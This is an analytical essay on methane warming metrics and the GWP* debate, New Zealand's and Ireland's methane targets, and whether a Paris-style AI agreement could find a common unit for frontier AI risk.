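| Version | Weight on this year | Weight on 20 years earlier | Steady 1 Mt source (Mt CO2-we a year) | New 1 Mt source (Mt CO2-we a year) |
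|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 140 |
| 2019 | 4 | 3.75 | 7.0 | 112 |
| 2021 | 4.53 | 4.25 | 7.8 | 127 |

Smith, Cain and Allen admit it is debatable whether a correction of this size is worth the extra complexity. The correction improves the match with modelled warming when the world cuts methane sharply, but worsens it when emissions stay high.

The coefficients in the 2019 split also assume that methane emissions rose over the past century or so and that the climate is still adjusting. Cain and colleagues point out that if emissions had built up very gradually over many centuries, holding them constant would add almost no further warming, but after a rapid recent rise they would have to fall by more than 0.3% a year to stop adding warming. So the formula should work better for the whole world than for a single country with an unusual emissions history.

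### Adding up the years

For CO2, warming is roughly proportional to the total that people have emitted. *Retrospective and projected warming-equivalent emissions*, a study of livestock, *Retrospective and projected warming-equivalent emissions from global livestock and cattle*, quotes the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. If CO2-we works as intended, the same multiplication should give methane's warming. Suppose a new source emits 1 Mt of methane a year for a century and then closes:

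| Years since the source opened | Total with GWP100 (Mt CO2e) | Total with GWP* (Mt CO2-we) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 560 | 2,537 |
| 50 | 1,400 | 2,772 |
| 100 | 2,800 | 3,164 |
| 120 (20 years after closing) | 2,800 | 784 |

The GWP* totals correspond to about 0.0011°C of warming after 20 years, 0.0014°C after 100, and 0.0004°C two decades after the source closes. The GWP100 total is far too low at first and about right after a century. After the source closes, it stays the same while the warming fades, because methane emissions can only add to it.

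The IPCC compared such totals with modelled methane warming in its Sixth Assessment Report, using one scenario with fairly high emissions and one with deep cuts. GWP100 matched the modelled warming well while methane emissions were rising, but not once they levelled off or fell. GWP20 matched the trend for a few decades and then greatly overestimated it, while GTP100 underestimated the warming throughout. GWP* and a related metric, combined GTP, came closer. The IPCC adds that GWP100 overstates the warming from constant methane emissions by a factor of 3 to 4, and understates the warming from a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years. The worked cases give similar ratios of 3.6 (28 ÷ 7.8) and 4.5 (127 ÷ 28).

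This comparison was not entirely fair. The IPCC notes that GWP and GTP were not designed for adding up emissions over centuries. The "actual" warming came from another simple climate model. Cain and colleagues had also fitted their split to global scenarios, so a good match with other global scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks.

Combined GTP offers a better check, because it comes straight from the response of the climate and involves no fitting to emission scenarios. Ordinary GTP compares a kilogram of methane with a kilogram of CO2. Combined GTP compares a lasting change in the *rate* of methane emissions with a single release of CO2:

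Combined GTP(*H*) = Δ*T* from 1 kg of methane every year(*H*) ÷ Δ*T* from 1 kg of CO2 once(*H*)

Combined GTP is measured in years, because it divides an effect per kilogram a year by an effect per kilogram. For non-fossil methane it is 2,675 years over a 50-year horizon and 3,228 over 100. A new source of 1 Mt of methane a year therefore causes about as much warming after 50 years as a single release of 2,675 Mt of CO2. For the same source, GWP* with the Sixth report's methane factor of 27 gives 2,673 Mt CO2-we after 50 years and 3,051 after 100, so the two methods agree closely. Combined GTP also depends much less on the horizon than ordinary GTP does, rising by a fifth between 50 and 100 years while ordinary GTP falls by more than half.

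The weakness of GWP* is that it assigns the whole amount of CO2 to the year in which methane emissions change, although the climate takes longer to respond. When emissions rise and then fall, the calculated warming peaks too early and drops too sharply, as Cain and colleagues observe in their 2021 paper, though the error is much smaller than GWP100's.

Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, consider a country that permanently cuts its methane emissions by 50 Mt a year. With a combined GTP rounded to 3,000 years, the equivalent is a one-time cut of 150 billion tonnes of CO2, which has a similar effect on peak warming. That amount of CO2 is more than two and a half times the world's current yearly emissions of all greenhouse gases in CO2e.

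The error from using GWP100 is moderate for the world's climate plans. Emission paths with an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C can have the same series of CO2e totals but lead to temperatures up to 0.17°C apart, depending on their mix of gases. The IPCC takes this estimate from Denison and colleagues and says the difference is about a fifth of the warming still to come on those paths.

### Two meanings of net zero

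The Paris Agreement calls for a balance between greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of this century. It doesn't specify which metric countries should use to measure that balance, and the choice affects how global temperature changes after they reach it.

A country whose only remaining emissions are a steady 1 Mt of methane a year must remove 28 Mt of CO2 from the air every year to reach net zero under GWP100. About 7.8 Mt of that cancels the slow warming that its methane still adds. The other 20 Mt cools the planet a little more each year, and over a century it adds up to 2 billion tonnes of CO2. Under GWP*, the country reaches net zero by removing 7.8 Mt a year, and its contribution to warming stays about level. If its methane emissions fall by 6% every 20 years, it needs no removals.

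The IPCC has high confidence that global net zero under GWP100 typically brings temperatures down from their peak, while net zero under GWP* or combined GTP keeps them about stable. The size of the fall under GWP100 depends on how much methane remains. If governments cut methane long before CO2, little methane is left to offset when they reach net zero, and temperatures stay near the peak. Net zero under GWP100 therefore does not fix a rate of cooling, whereas with GWP* a government can choose one by setting a target below zero. According to Collins and Frame, cooling of 0.25°C per century requires net emissions of about −5.5 billion tonnes a year.

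The Paris Agreement's text permits both readings. *GWP\* is a model, not a metric* (Meinshausen and Nicholls, 2022) argues that the agreement's temperature goal allows temperatures to fall slightly after they peak, and that balancing emissions and removals under GWP100 would produce such a fall. Cain and colleagues (2021) treat the balance as a means to the temperature goal, and point out that more than a quarter of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little overshoot do not reach net zero under GWP100 by 2100.

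The case for aiming to lower the temperature has become stronger, because even UNEP's most optimistic scenario now overshoots 1.5°C, and holding the temperature at its peak would miss that goal. A government could still aim for a fall using GWP*, but it would have to say so, because switching to GWP* while keeping the words "net zero" would weaken its pledge.

### Whether GWP* is a metric at all

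Meinshausen and Nicholls call GWP* an excellent model for estimating the temperature effect of a series of emissions, but they object to proposals to replace GWP100 with it, because GWP100 serves a different purpose. In their view, a metric should convert between gases like an exchange rate, reflect the effect of one more tonne, show governments whether they are on track, fit existing climate policy, and be simple enough for non-specialists. They think GWP* could meet only the first of these criteria.

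Meinshausen and Nicholls's main new evidence is that GWP* results swing widely from year to year. Because the formula subtracts one large number from another that is nearly equal, small changes in methane have large effects on the result. If the steady herd emits 1% more methane this year, its CO2-we rises by 16%, from 7.8 to 9.1 Mt. When they recalculated New Zealand's past emissions, the country's total rose by 1.5% between 1986 and 1989 under GWP100 but fell by 29% under the current GWP* formula. A government or a carbon market could hardly rely on such figures. The 20-year gap already smooths them, since it has the same effect as tracking the yearly change in a 20-year average.

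National inventories make this worse. If a country used the IPCC's 2006 default for a dairy cow (117 kg of methane a year) for the earlier year and the 2019 default (126 kg) for today, an unchanged herd would count for 17.6 Mt CO2-we instead of 7.8. Recalculating the earlier year solves the problem only for countries that have data for it. A developing country that starts its yearly series in 2020, as the Paris rules allow, will have no official figure from 20 years earlier until 2040.

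The "wrong sign" objection is less convincing. A herd whose methane emissions have fallen by 10% has a negative CO2-we, though the 0.9 Mt it still emits makes the planet warmer than it would be without the herd. Meinshausen and Nicholls argue that a metric should compare the world with a given emission to the world without it, which would never give methane a negative value. GWP* gives a negative figure because it combines the effect of today's emissions with the declining warming from earlier ones.

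They are right about the yearly total, but the formula gives the right sign for a single extra tonne. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively*, which uses a slightly higher methane factor, counts one tonne of methane as 128 tonnes of CO2 emitted now and 120 tonnes removed 20 years later, so the sum is positive. The herd's −4.8 Mt measures how the herd's warming is changing, and it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of this year's emissions.

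But GWP* is awkward to use for offsetting, because a tonne of methane has one value today and another in 20 years. Suppose a company wants to cancel 1,000 tonnes of CO2 by preventing methane emissions. With GWP100, it prevents about 36 tonnes once. With GWP*, it prevents 7.8 tonnes now, but 20 years later most of the benefit has gone, so it must prevent another 7.3 tonnes, and then slightly less every 20 years after that. This better reflects how much longer CO2 stays in the atmosphere than methane, but it requires a contract that runs for generations.

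GWP* also fits poorly with existing policy. Meinshausen and Nicholls recalculated the emissions of 191 countries and found that for many of them, the change between 1990 and 2018 differs by 50%, 100% or more depending on the method. To adopt GWP*, governments would have to rewrite their pledges from scratch. They would also have to decide how to treat countries with different histories, because two herds of the same size can count for 127 Mt and 7.8 Mt in the same year.

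The researchers who developed GWP* had conceded part of this before the criticism appeared, when Cain and colleagues described it in 2021 as "effectively a simple climate model in a single equation". Allen told Dwyer (2025), in *Q&A*, that they had been reluctant to name the method, that it was unfortunate people had "latched onto" it, and that one could forget about GWP* and run a climate model instead. In Allen's view, GWP* is a handy way to work out how much warming an activity causes, but no metric can determine what a government should do about that warming. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who has criticised the use of GWP* in national targets, told Dwyer that the method is good at any level and that the debate is about its application.

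The label probably matters less than the critique's title suggests. GWP100 also comes from climate models, including the carbon-cycle models behind its CO2 curve. In practice, GWP100 gives one number that anyone can apply to any tonne, while GWP* needs 20 years of emissions history. GWP* is clearly better for estimating how a country's emissions affect the temperature. A fixed factor is easier to use for trading tonnes or checking a yearly target, even though it misstates the warming.

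Governments could avoid part of the choice by stating separate targets for long-lived and short-lived gases. *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022), which Rogelj co-authored, calls for this. National inventories already list each gas in tonnes, but many pledges for 2030 give only a combined total in CO2e. Separate figures would let anyone estimate the warming using GWP*, combined GTP or a full climate model, and the official total could stay in CO2e.

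## National methane targets based on warming

Under GWP*, a country's total depends on both the size of its methane emissions and how they have changed, so a small emitter can look worse than a large one. Suppose two countries have the same population. Country A has emitted 1 Mt of methane a year for decades. Country B is building up its dairy herds, and its emissions have risen from 0.1 to 0.2 Mt a year over 20 years.

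| | Methane 20 years ago (Mt) | Methane this year (Mt) | Mt CO2e this year | Mt CO2-we this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Country B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 13.5 |

B emits a fifth as much methane as A, but its total under GWP* is about 1.7 times A's. The calculation is correct because B's growing herds are adding more new warming than A's steady ones. A's herds, however, maintain a much larger amount of warming that they caused earlier. Such results become a problem when governments use them to set targets.

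A "no additional warming" target requires that a country's methane cause no more warming than it had caused by a chosen base year. Under the GWP* formula, A and B would each meet this target by cutting their methane emissions by about 6% over the next 20 years. A could then emit 0.94 Mt a year and B 0.19 Mt. Critics call this grandfathering, because a country's past emissions determine how much it may emit in future.

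### Responsibility for past warming

In a 2019 study of this problem, Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, another climate scientist, ranked countries by methane emissions per person. Dwyer reports that New Zealand moved from the high emitters under GWP100 to the low emitters under GWP*. Rogelj warned that a country with high emissions could earn credits for "very minor, unambitious reductions". If country A cut its methane by 10% over 20 years, its total would be −4.8 Mt CO2-we, and it might try to sell that as a credit to a country such as B.

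Rogelj suggests applying GWP* to the whole world instead and giving each country a methane budget based on its population. A and B together emit 1.2 Mt, so an equal split would give them 0.6 Mt each. A would have to cut its emissions by 40%, while B could triple its own.

Going back to GWP100 doesn't solve the problem, because any target set as a percentage of past emissions favours the countries that emitted most. If both countries promised to cut their CO2e by 25%, A could still emit five times as much as B. But each year's total under GWP100 does at least show that A emits more.

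Defenders of GWP* reply that responsibility for past warming is a separate political choice. Myles Allen compares A to a country that got rich by burning coal and then cut its CO2 emissions to zero. People would call that country climate-neutral, although the warming from its past emissions remains. In *Methane science and target review*, a study for the New Zealand government, Shadbolt, Frame and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that net zero CO2 grandfathers past warming exactly as a no-additional-warming target does for methane.

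The comparison works for temperature, but the two countries have different options. The coal country can undo its past warming only by taking CO2 out of the air. Most of A's warming would fade within a few decades if A stopped emitting, but A maintains it by releasing another 1 Mt every year. Critics can therefore object to A's current emissions as well as its past ones.

### New Zealand's review

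New Zealand was the first country to write a target of this kind into law. Its earlier targets, set in 2019, required net zero emissions by 2050 for every greenhouse gas except biogenic methane, which the law defines as methane from farming and waste. Biogenic methane had to fall 10% below its 2017 level by 2030 and 24 to 47% below it by 2050. Digestion in cattle, sheep and other livestock produces 85% of the country's methane.

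The range of 24 to 47% matches one in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. In the report's global scenarios that limited warming to 1.5°C, the middle half of the cuts in agricultural methane from 2010 levels fell within this range. Shadbolt and colleagues point out that the IPCC offered these scenarios as illustrations and did not design them for individual countries.

The National and ACT parties agreed in their coalition deal to review the methane target against the principle of no additional warming. In June 2024 their government appointed Shadbolt, Frame and three other scientists to a panel. The government asked the panel which cuts would keep the warming from New Zealand's biogenic methane at or below its 2017 level, but did not ask it to recommend a target. Allen was one of the panel's two peer reviewers.

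The panel used a simple climate model, FaIR2.1, rather than GWP*. It calculated New Zealand's contribution as the difference between global warming with and without the country's biogenic methane. It then tested a range of straight-line cuts up to 2050 in eight scenarios for the rest of the world. These were the smallest cuts that passed:

| What the rest of the world does | Cut needed by 2050, from 2017 |
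|---|---|
| Cuts emissions fast enough for 1.5°C | 24% |
| Cuts emissions fast enough for 2°C | 14% |
| Follows a middle path, close to current trends | 15% |
| Grows more unequal (two scenarios) | 11% or 24% |
| Turns to national rivalry or fossil-fuelled growth (three scenarios) | 1% |

New Zealand had already achieved the 1% by 2022. The country can do less when others do less because the panel measured only New Zealand's own contribution to warming, and each extra tonne of methane traps less heat when the air already contains more. If other countries cut their methane sharply, each tonne from New Zealand has a stronger effect, so New Zealand must emit fewer tonnes to keep its contribution constant. The mix of other gases also matters. In the unequal world that requires a 24% cut, it changes air chemistry so that methane lasts longer.

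The panel concluded that a cut of 14 to 15% would be enough unless global emissions fell very fast. Its fuller model required a larger cut than the GWP* rule of thumb, a fall of 0.3% a year, which would have meant a cut of only about 10% between 2017 and 2050. Raising or lowering New Zealand's whole emissions record by 16% made no material difference. Earlier studies, including one that three farming groups funded, had found similar results.

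### The Commission's advice and the government's decision

The Climate Change Commission, New Zealand's independent adviser, reached a very different conclusion the same month the panel reported to ministers. The Commission's *2024 review of the 2050 emissions target* (2024) recommends a methane cut of at least 35 to 47% by 2050 and net emissions of −20 Mt CO2e for all other gases, including emissions from international shipping and aviation.

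The law allows the Commission to recommend a new target only if circumstances have changed significantly. The Commission found that many comparable countries had adopted stronger targets, that the world was no longer on track for 1.5°C, and that warming was doing more harm than scientists had expected in 2019. Delay would also pass more of the burden to future generations. It added that if every country caused as much warming per person as New Zealand, the world would warm by more than 5°C in the coming decades.

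The panel calculated what would hold New Zealand's methane warming at its 2017 level, while the Commission considered how much the country ought to contribute to the 1.5°C goal, so a government could accept all of the panel's physics and still follow the Commission's advice. If it chose a weaker methane target, it would need steeper cuts elsewhere to avoid adding to global warming, as the Commission explained in 1News' *Methane target tweak requires steeper action elsewhere* (2024).

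In October 2025 the Ministry for the Environment announced a methane reduction target of 14 to 24%. The government kept the 10% target for 2030 and the net zero target for the other gases.

| | Cut in biogenic methane by 2050 | Methane remaining (Mt a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 law | 24–47% | 1.03–0.72 |
| Commission's advice | 35–47% | 0.88–0.72 |
| New target | 14–24% | 1.17–1.03 |

The government gave its reasons in the Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025). Farming and other primary industries produce a tenth of the country's GDP and more than four fifths of its goods exports. In the government's modelling, farm output in 2050 is 17% lower under the Commission's targets than under existing policy, and GDP is 2.2% lower. These estimates cover the Commission's whole package, not the methane target alone. The ministry describes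 the economic gain from the government's own target as small and gives no figure for it.

The same analysis found that the Commission's package would reduce the warming New Zealand causes by only 3 to 5% by 2050, but by 20 to 27% by 2100. It also assumed that existing policies would cut methane by about 25% by 2050, which is more than the target the government chose.

The bottom of the new range also fits poorly with the law's 1.5°C goal. In the panel's modelling, a 14% cut avoids additional warming only if the rest of the world does too little to limit warming to 1.5°C. A 24% cut, the minimum under the old law, avoided additional warming in all eight scenarios. The government could answer that the world is likely to miss 1.5°C, but its target would then depend on other countries doing too little.

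New Zealand's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* put the new range into law on 17 December 2025, nine days after the bill was introduced. It requires a review of the methane target by the end of 2040. The review must consider what would be needed to cause no additional warming, as well as progress in New Zealand and abroad. If New Zealand meets its 2030 target and then follows a straight line towards a 14% cut by 2050, it will have cut 12% by 2040. If the review then calls for 24%, the country would have to cut another 12 percentage points in ten years.

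New Zealand is already struggling to meet its 2030 methane target. Argus Media's *New Zealand off track for 2030 methane emissions target* (2026) reports that meeting it will take either lower farm production or wider use of methane-reducing technology. The government has also dropped its predecessor's plan to tax farm methane.

The November 2026 election left the governing parties one seat short of a majority, and they now need the Opportunity Party to form a government, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026). Opportunity had promised in September to bring the methane target into line with the Commission's advice, which Greenpeace welcomed in *Opportunity climate policy a step in the right direction* (2026). But its leader, Qiulae Wong, has since said that the party's condition for joining a coalition is largely to preserve the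 status quo. This means staying in the Paris Agreement and keeping the Commission, according to NEWS WIRE's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026). The 14 to 24% target could therefore survive the coalition talks.

### Ireland and temperature neutrality

In Ireland, the debate is about "temperature neutrality", which applies the same idea to all of a country's gases, so falling methane emissions can offset continuing CO2 emissions. If a herd's methane falls from 1 to 0.76 Mt a year over 20 years, its emissions under GWP* are −22.6 Mt CO2-we in the final year, enough to offset 22.6 Mt of CO2 from power stations. If the herd then stays the same size for another 20 years, its figure rises to 6 Mt CO2-we and no longer offsets any CO2.

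Michelle Cain, one of the scientists who developed GWP*, pointed out this risk for New Zealand in 2019. If the country cut its methane by 24%, it could call itself climate-neutral almost at once, which Cain described as a "free pass to all the other sectors, courtesy of New Zealand's farmers".

Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council proposed temperature-neutral options for the country's carbon budgets in December 2024. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to recognise the "distinct characteristics" of biogenic methane and to press for a new classification in the EU and beyond. The agriculture department told Dwyer that this did not mean using GWP*. As of October 2025, the government had not settled the budgets for 2031 to 2040, and the climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, had "not formed a definitive view" on temperature neutrality.

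In a 2025 study, Colm Duffy and colleagues compared a temperature-neutral path for Ireland with a net zero path for all gases and two paths that set separate goals for methane. They ran each through MAGICC, another simple climate model, and assumed that the rest of the world cut emissions in line with limiting warming to 2°C. On the temperature-neutral path, Ireland's contribution to warming stopped being stable as early as 2056. A country's methane has a stronger effect as the rest of the world emits less, so a target that depends on other countries' emissions changes as those emissions change.

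They also found that Ireland's farm methane per person was 6.3 times an equal global share in 2020 and would still be more than six times that share in 2050. Only 0.3% of Ireland's exports of meat, dairy and other animal foods go to poor countries that lack food, although supporters of livestock farming often cite food security. In the researchers' view, temperature neutrality would let Ireland keep emissions that those countries need for their own farms.

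J. Wheatley defended temperature neutrality in a published comment on the study. The researchers quote the main arguments in *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’* (Duffy, Doedens and colleagues, 2026). Wheatley held that Ireland's share of the EU's warming matters more than its share of emissions. Irish methane would fall by 41% on a temperature-neutral path, compared with 24% for the EU on its path to net zero. Wheatley also argued that GWP100 lacks scientific rigour and dismissed much of the fairness argument as "normative perspectives".

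Temperature neutrality can be a hard target for farmers. Because it covers every gas, it can require deep methane cuts, such as the 41% cut here, to make up for CO2 and nitrous oxide. Duffy and colleagues reply that Ireland has more to cut, because its farm methane has risen by about 13% since 1990 while the EU's has fallen by more than 20%. Even after the 41% cut, Ireland would emit 67.5 kg of methane per person from farming and land, against 12.2 kg in the rest of the EU. Duffy and colleagues add that methane cuts would replace cuts in the other two gases, and that Ireland would remove less CO2 from the air.

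Ireland also has legal duties that a national temperature target can't replace. EU rules require it to cut emissions by 42% between 2005 and 2030, measured in CO2e. If it did less, other member states would have to do more, and some might then adopt temperature neutrality too, which Duffy and colleagues call a "race to the bottom".

They illustrate the race with a diagram and have no evidence that governments are following one another in this way. But the risk is more serious than their diagram suggests, given the New Zealand panel's results. If many countries adopted such targets and global methane stayed high, the cut each country needed to avoid additional warming would also shrink. New Zealand's would fall from 24% towards 1%, so countries could keep meeting their national targets while the world missed the global target.

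The fairness argument is harder to settle with a model. An equal share per person is a moral choice, as Wheatley implies, but so is letting each country keep its present level of warming. Ireland also exports much of its meat and milk, and one could assign some of the methane to consumers abroad.

### Scientists, farmers and campaigners

Scientists have twice objected publicly to such targets. In June 2025 an international group of climate scientists advised New Zealand against using GWP*, writing in an open letter that Dwyer describes that it "creates the expectation that current high levels of methane emissions are allowed to continue". In May 2026, 42 scientists and academics published a broader statement that also covered temperature neutrality and no additional warming. According to University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026), they are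 concerned that high-emitting countries and companies may use these approaches to justify weaker methane cuts.

Allen finds this objection strange. The world has a temperature goal, so governments need to know how much warming each activity causes. Allen told Dwyer that critics were in effect calling it "a bad thing to know the warming impact of our actions". But Allen doesn't defend current herds and considers livestock farming unsustainable globally. If the sector cut its methane emissions faster than 3% a decade, it could undo some of the warming it has caused.

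Allen and the critics mostly agree about the physics, and the critics worry about how governments will use it. New Zealand's experience supports part of that worry, because its government started with the principle of no additional warming and ended with a lower target. But the panel's calculation didn't require a lower target, since the old minimum of 24% also satisfied the principle.

Farming groups see the approach as fairer to them, according to RNZ's *'Self-serving' methane change could mix science with political views* (2024). The article also reports that the head of a climate group feared the government would present politics as scientific fact. In Just Food's *New Zealand cuts biogenic methane emissions targets*, Wayne Langford of Federated Farmers, a lobby group, welcomed the new target. He said that it matched the cut needed, according to research, to stop farmers from adding to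 warming, and that a methane tax would have closed farms and moved production to less efficient countries.

The second point could be right, but it is an argument against a tax and doesn't show how large the national cut should be. The first point depends on the assumption that holding warming steady is enough, which is what the critics dispute. Lawyers for Climate Action's *Methane Matters* (2024) quotes Kristen Green of the consultancy Kapiti Climate Insights, who objected that New Zealand would keep its current share of the world's methane warming instead of making deep cuts.

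Livestock groups elsewhere have taken up the idea. The UK's National Farmers' Union favours GWP* for farm methane, and Cattle Australia has urged the industry to replace its net zero target with a "climate-neutral" one. In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of California, Davis used GWP* to conclude that US cattle had added no warming since 1986. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the centre behind the study gets almost all its funding from industry donations. Its director, Frank Mitloehner, says that it has both public and private funding and that farmers still need to cut methane.

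Greenpeace International commissioned a study that appeared in October 2026, just before the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) reports the study's main result, that 10 billion tonnes of emissions would go "unaccounted for" this decade if the ten largest meat and dairy exporters followed New Zealand.

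That is about 1.7% of what the world would emit in ten years at the 2025 rate. It is a difference between two ways of counting, and it would become extra gas in the air only if weaker targets led countries to emit more. Greenpeace wrongly suggests that New Zealand now measures its emissions this way, but the country's inventory still multiplies methane by 28. Greenpeace also says in the release that GWP* counts steady methane emissions as no extra warming, which was true only of the 2018 version.

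### Separate targets for each gas

Separate targets would settle part of this dispute. If a country sets one target for methane and another for CO2, nobody needs a conversion factor to check whether it has met them. The country also can't use a small cut in methane to excuse continuing to burn coal, as it could under temperature neutrality. According to Shadbolt and colleagues, most scientists who work on comparing gases support separate figures.

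New Zealand has had a separate target for methane since 2019 but still had a bitter argument over it. Without a common unit, the argument was about how much methane the country should cut, which no metric can determine.

The government still needs conversion factors despite having separate targets, because New Zealand's emissions budgets, which limit its total emissions over several years, cover all gases in CO2e. The Ministry for the Environment expects emissions to exceed the 2031 to 2035 budget by about 9.2 Mt, and estimates that aiming for the low end of the methane target range could double that excess. The government would then have to find other cuts equal to the same amount in CO2e, and industries that emit CO2 might have to make them.

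The best-known separate target for methane is the Global Methane Pledge, which governments launched at the 2021 climate conference. Its goal is a 30% cut in global methane emissions. It has no national shares, so the question that divides A and B does not arise.

Progress on cutting methane emissions has been poor. Shadbolt and colleagues cite a UN estimate that people emitted 350 Mt of methane in 2023, 8% more than in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenario for that year. According to the UN Environment Programme's latest count, emissions held steady in 2025, when they should have been falling quickly.

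COP31 ended in November 2026 without an overall agreement. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that countries made various pledges outside the formal talks. The conference did adopt several separate decisions. Chatterjee and Kung's *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) lists them by subject, including finance, adaptation and technology, but none is specifically about methane. Talks on the features of national pledges, where governments could have asked for separate figures for each gas, also failed and will continue at the next conference.

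## What a common unit requires, and how frontier AI risk differs

Governments share a unit for climate pledges, even though they disagree about how to weigh methane in it. Several writers have proposed an AI agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement, but most of them don't specify a common unit for AI risk.

### Proposals for an AI agreement

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes that countries make commitments on AI and strengthen them over time, as they do on climate. They would also agree on how to define frontier models, and on mandatory incident reports and independent tests of the riskiest systems. Palacio counts reliable measurement among the Paris Agreement's strengths but doesn't say what countries would measure in the AI version.

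*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (Harvard International Review, 2025) is more cautious, arguing that letting countries choose their own targets probably brought more of them into the Paris Agreement but also lets them promise little and rely on everyone else. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) prefers binding agreements to control or limit advanced AI, since climate negotiators needed 21 years of conferences to reach a pact whose emission cuts are voluntary. Neither article says how to measure a country's contribution.

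Other proposals start from the UN climate convention. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (World Internet Conference, 2025) proposes a framework centred on the UN, because AI risks cross borders and national rules alone can't contain them. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests a broad treaty with more specific protocols. One protocol could sort AI systems into tiers, with no international rules for low-risk systems and licences for riskier ones. The tiers would determine which rules apply to each system, but they wouldn't produce a total for risk across systems.

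Proposals that name a unit nearly always choose compute, the computing used to train or run AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the compute used to train any one system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would require audits above a compute threshold. In both cases the same limit applies to everyone, so there are no national pledges of different sizes to add up. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes something closer to a carbon market, with a total cap and tradable compute permits, but AI developers would hold the permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes tradable permits, for the compute used to run AI products, and its aim is efficiency.

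So the proposals closest to the Paris Agreement have national pledges but no unit, and the proposals with a unit have no national pledges. To combine the two, a unit would have to meet six conditions, judging by the climate case:

1. Every contribution acts on the same outcome.
2. Each contribution can be assigned to one country.
3. The effects add up.
4. The conversion factors are known and fairly stable.
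5. People can count the quantity and check the count.
6. When the number improves, the outcome improves too.

### One shared outcome

CO2, methane and nitrous oxide all spread around the globe, so a tonne of CO2 from Peru has the same effect on global temperature as a tonne from Poland. The gases cause warming over different periods, which is why methane's conversion factor is disputed, but cutting any of them reduces warming.

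Experts on frontier AI don't agree on a single outcome. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, named only the first two, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Finke adds that governments might also want to prevent mass unemployment or a breakdown of military deterrence.

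A policy can reduce one of these risks and increase another. Suppose governments merged all frontier development into one international project. Companies would no longer race each other, which should make loss of control less likely. But Finke warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single member state, so concentration of power might get worse.

Governments could narrow the goal to misuse, loss of control and large accidents, and express all three as expected deaths. This would give them a single outcome, like temperature for climate. They would still have to decide whether a small chance of human extinction is worse than a large chance of a smaller disaster with the same expected deaths, which is a value judgement like the choice of time horizon for methane.

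### Which country gets the credit

National inventories have some arbitrary rules, such as the one for fuel that lorries carry across borders. But they count most tonnes exactly once, and the country that counts a tonne can usually prevent it.

Now take an AI model that a company based in country A trains in data centres in country C, on chips from country B. People use it everywhere, and someone in country D uses it to plan an attack. There are at least four ways to assign the risk:

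| Rule | Country that counts the risk | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | C | The company can move its next training run |
| Where the developer is based | A | The company can move its headquarters or use a subsidiary |
| Who supplied the chips | B | B may not know what buyers use them for |
| Where people use the model | D and everyone else | Most users' governments had no say in how it was built |

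Governments could pick one of these rules, as they did for lorries. Deciding who gets credit for prevention is harder. A could ban the training run, B could refuse to sell the chips, and C could refuse to host it. Each could truthfully claim to have stopped the whole run, and if all three claims were added to a global total, one cancelled run would count three times. Coal raises the same problem, because the country that mines it and the country that burns it can each prevent the emissions. Inventories avoid double counting by giving all the credit to the country that burns it. An AI agreement could likewise give all the credit to the country that hosts the data centre, but then A and B would get none for using their power over the developer and the chips.

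Nearly every country emits enough greenhouse gas to have something to cut, but Perlo points out that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control AI development. Many countries have no frontier developer, advanced chip industry or large data centres. If the unit were training compute, most countries would start at zero and so have nothing to pledge.

They could still test models, fund safety research, screen orders for synthetic DNA or protect their power grids against AI-assisted attacks. Protecting a power grid resembles building a sea wall, which protects people from climate change but doesn't count towards a country's CO2e target. An AI agreement could likewise keep such work outside the unit and ask countries to report it separately. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that broad cooperation must not weaken the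 accountability of leading developers and the states with the most power over them. That is a reason to be wary of a unit that lets many small contributions make up for one large failure.

### Whether the effects add up

Suppose eleven countries each emit 100 Mt CO2e a year. If ten of them halve their emissions and the eleventh does nothing, the total falls by 45%, from 1,100 to 600 Mt, and the planet warms more slowly. The eleventh country's inaction is unfair to the others, but it doesn't cancel out their cuts.

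Now suppose each country carries out ten large AI training runs a year. Ten countries halve theirs, and the total falls from 110 to 60, again by 45%. But the eleventh country is building the most dangerous system in the world. If most of the risk comes from that system, the other ten have given up half their training runs for a small gain in safety.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose each country's AI work has an independent chance *p* of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, and halving a country's training runs halves its *p*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

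1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₁)

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Before | After ten countries halve their runs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven countries at 0.5% | 5.36% | 2.96% | 45% |
| Ten countries at 0.1%, the eleventh at 5% | 5.95% | 5.47% | 8% |

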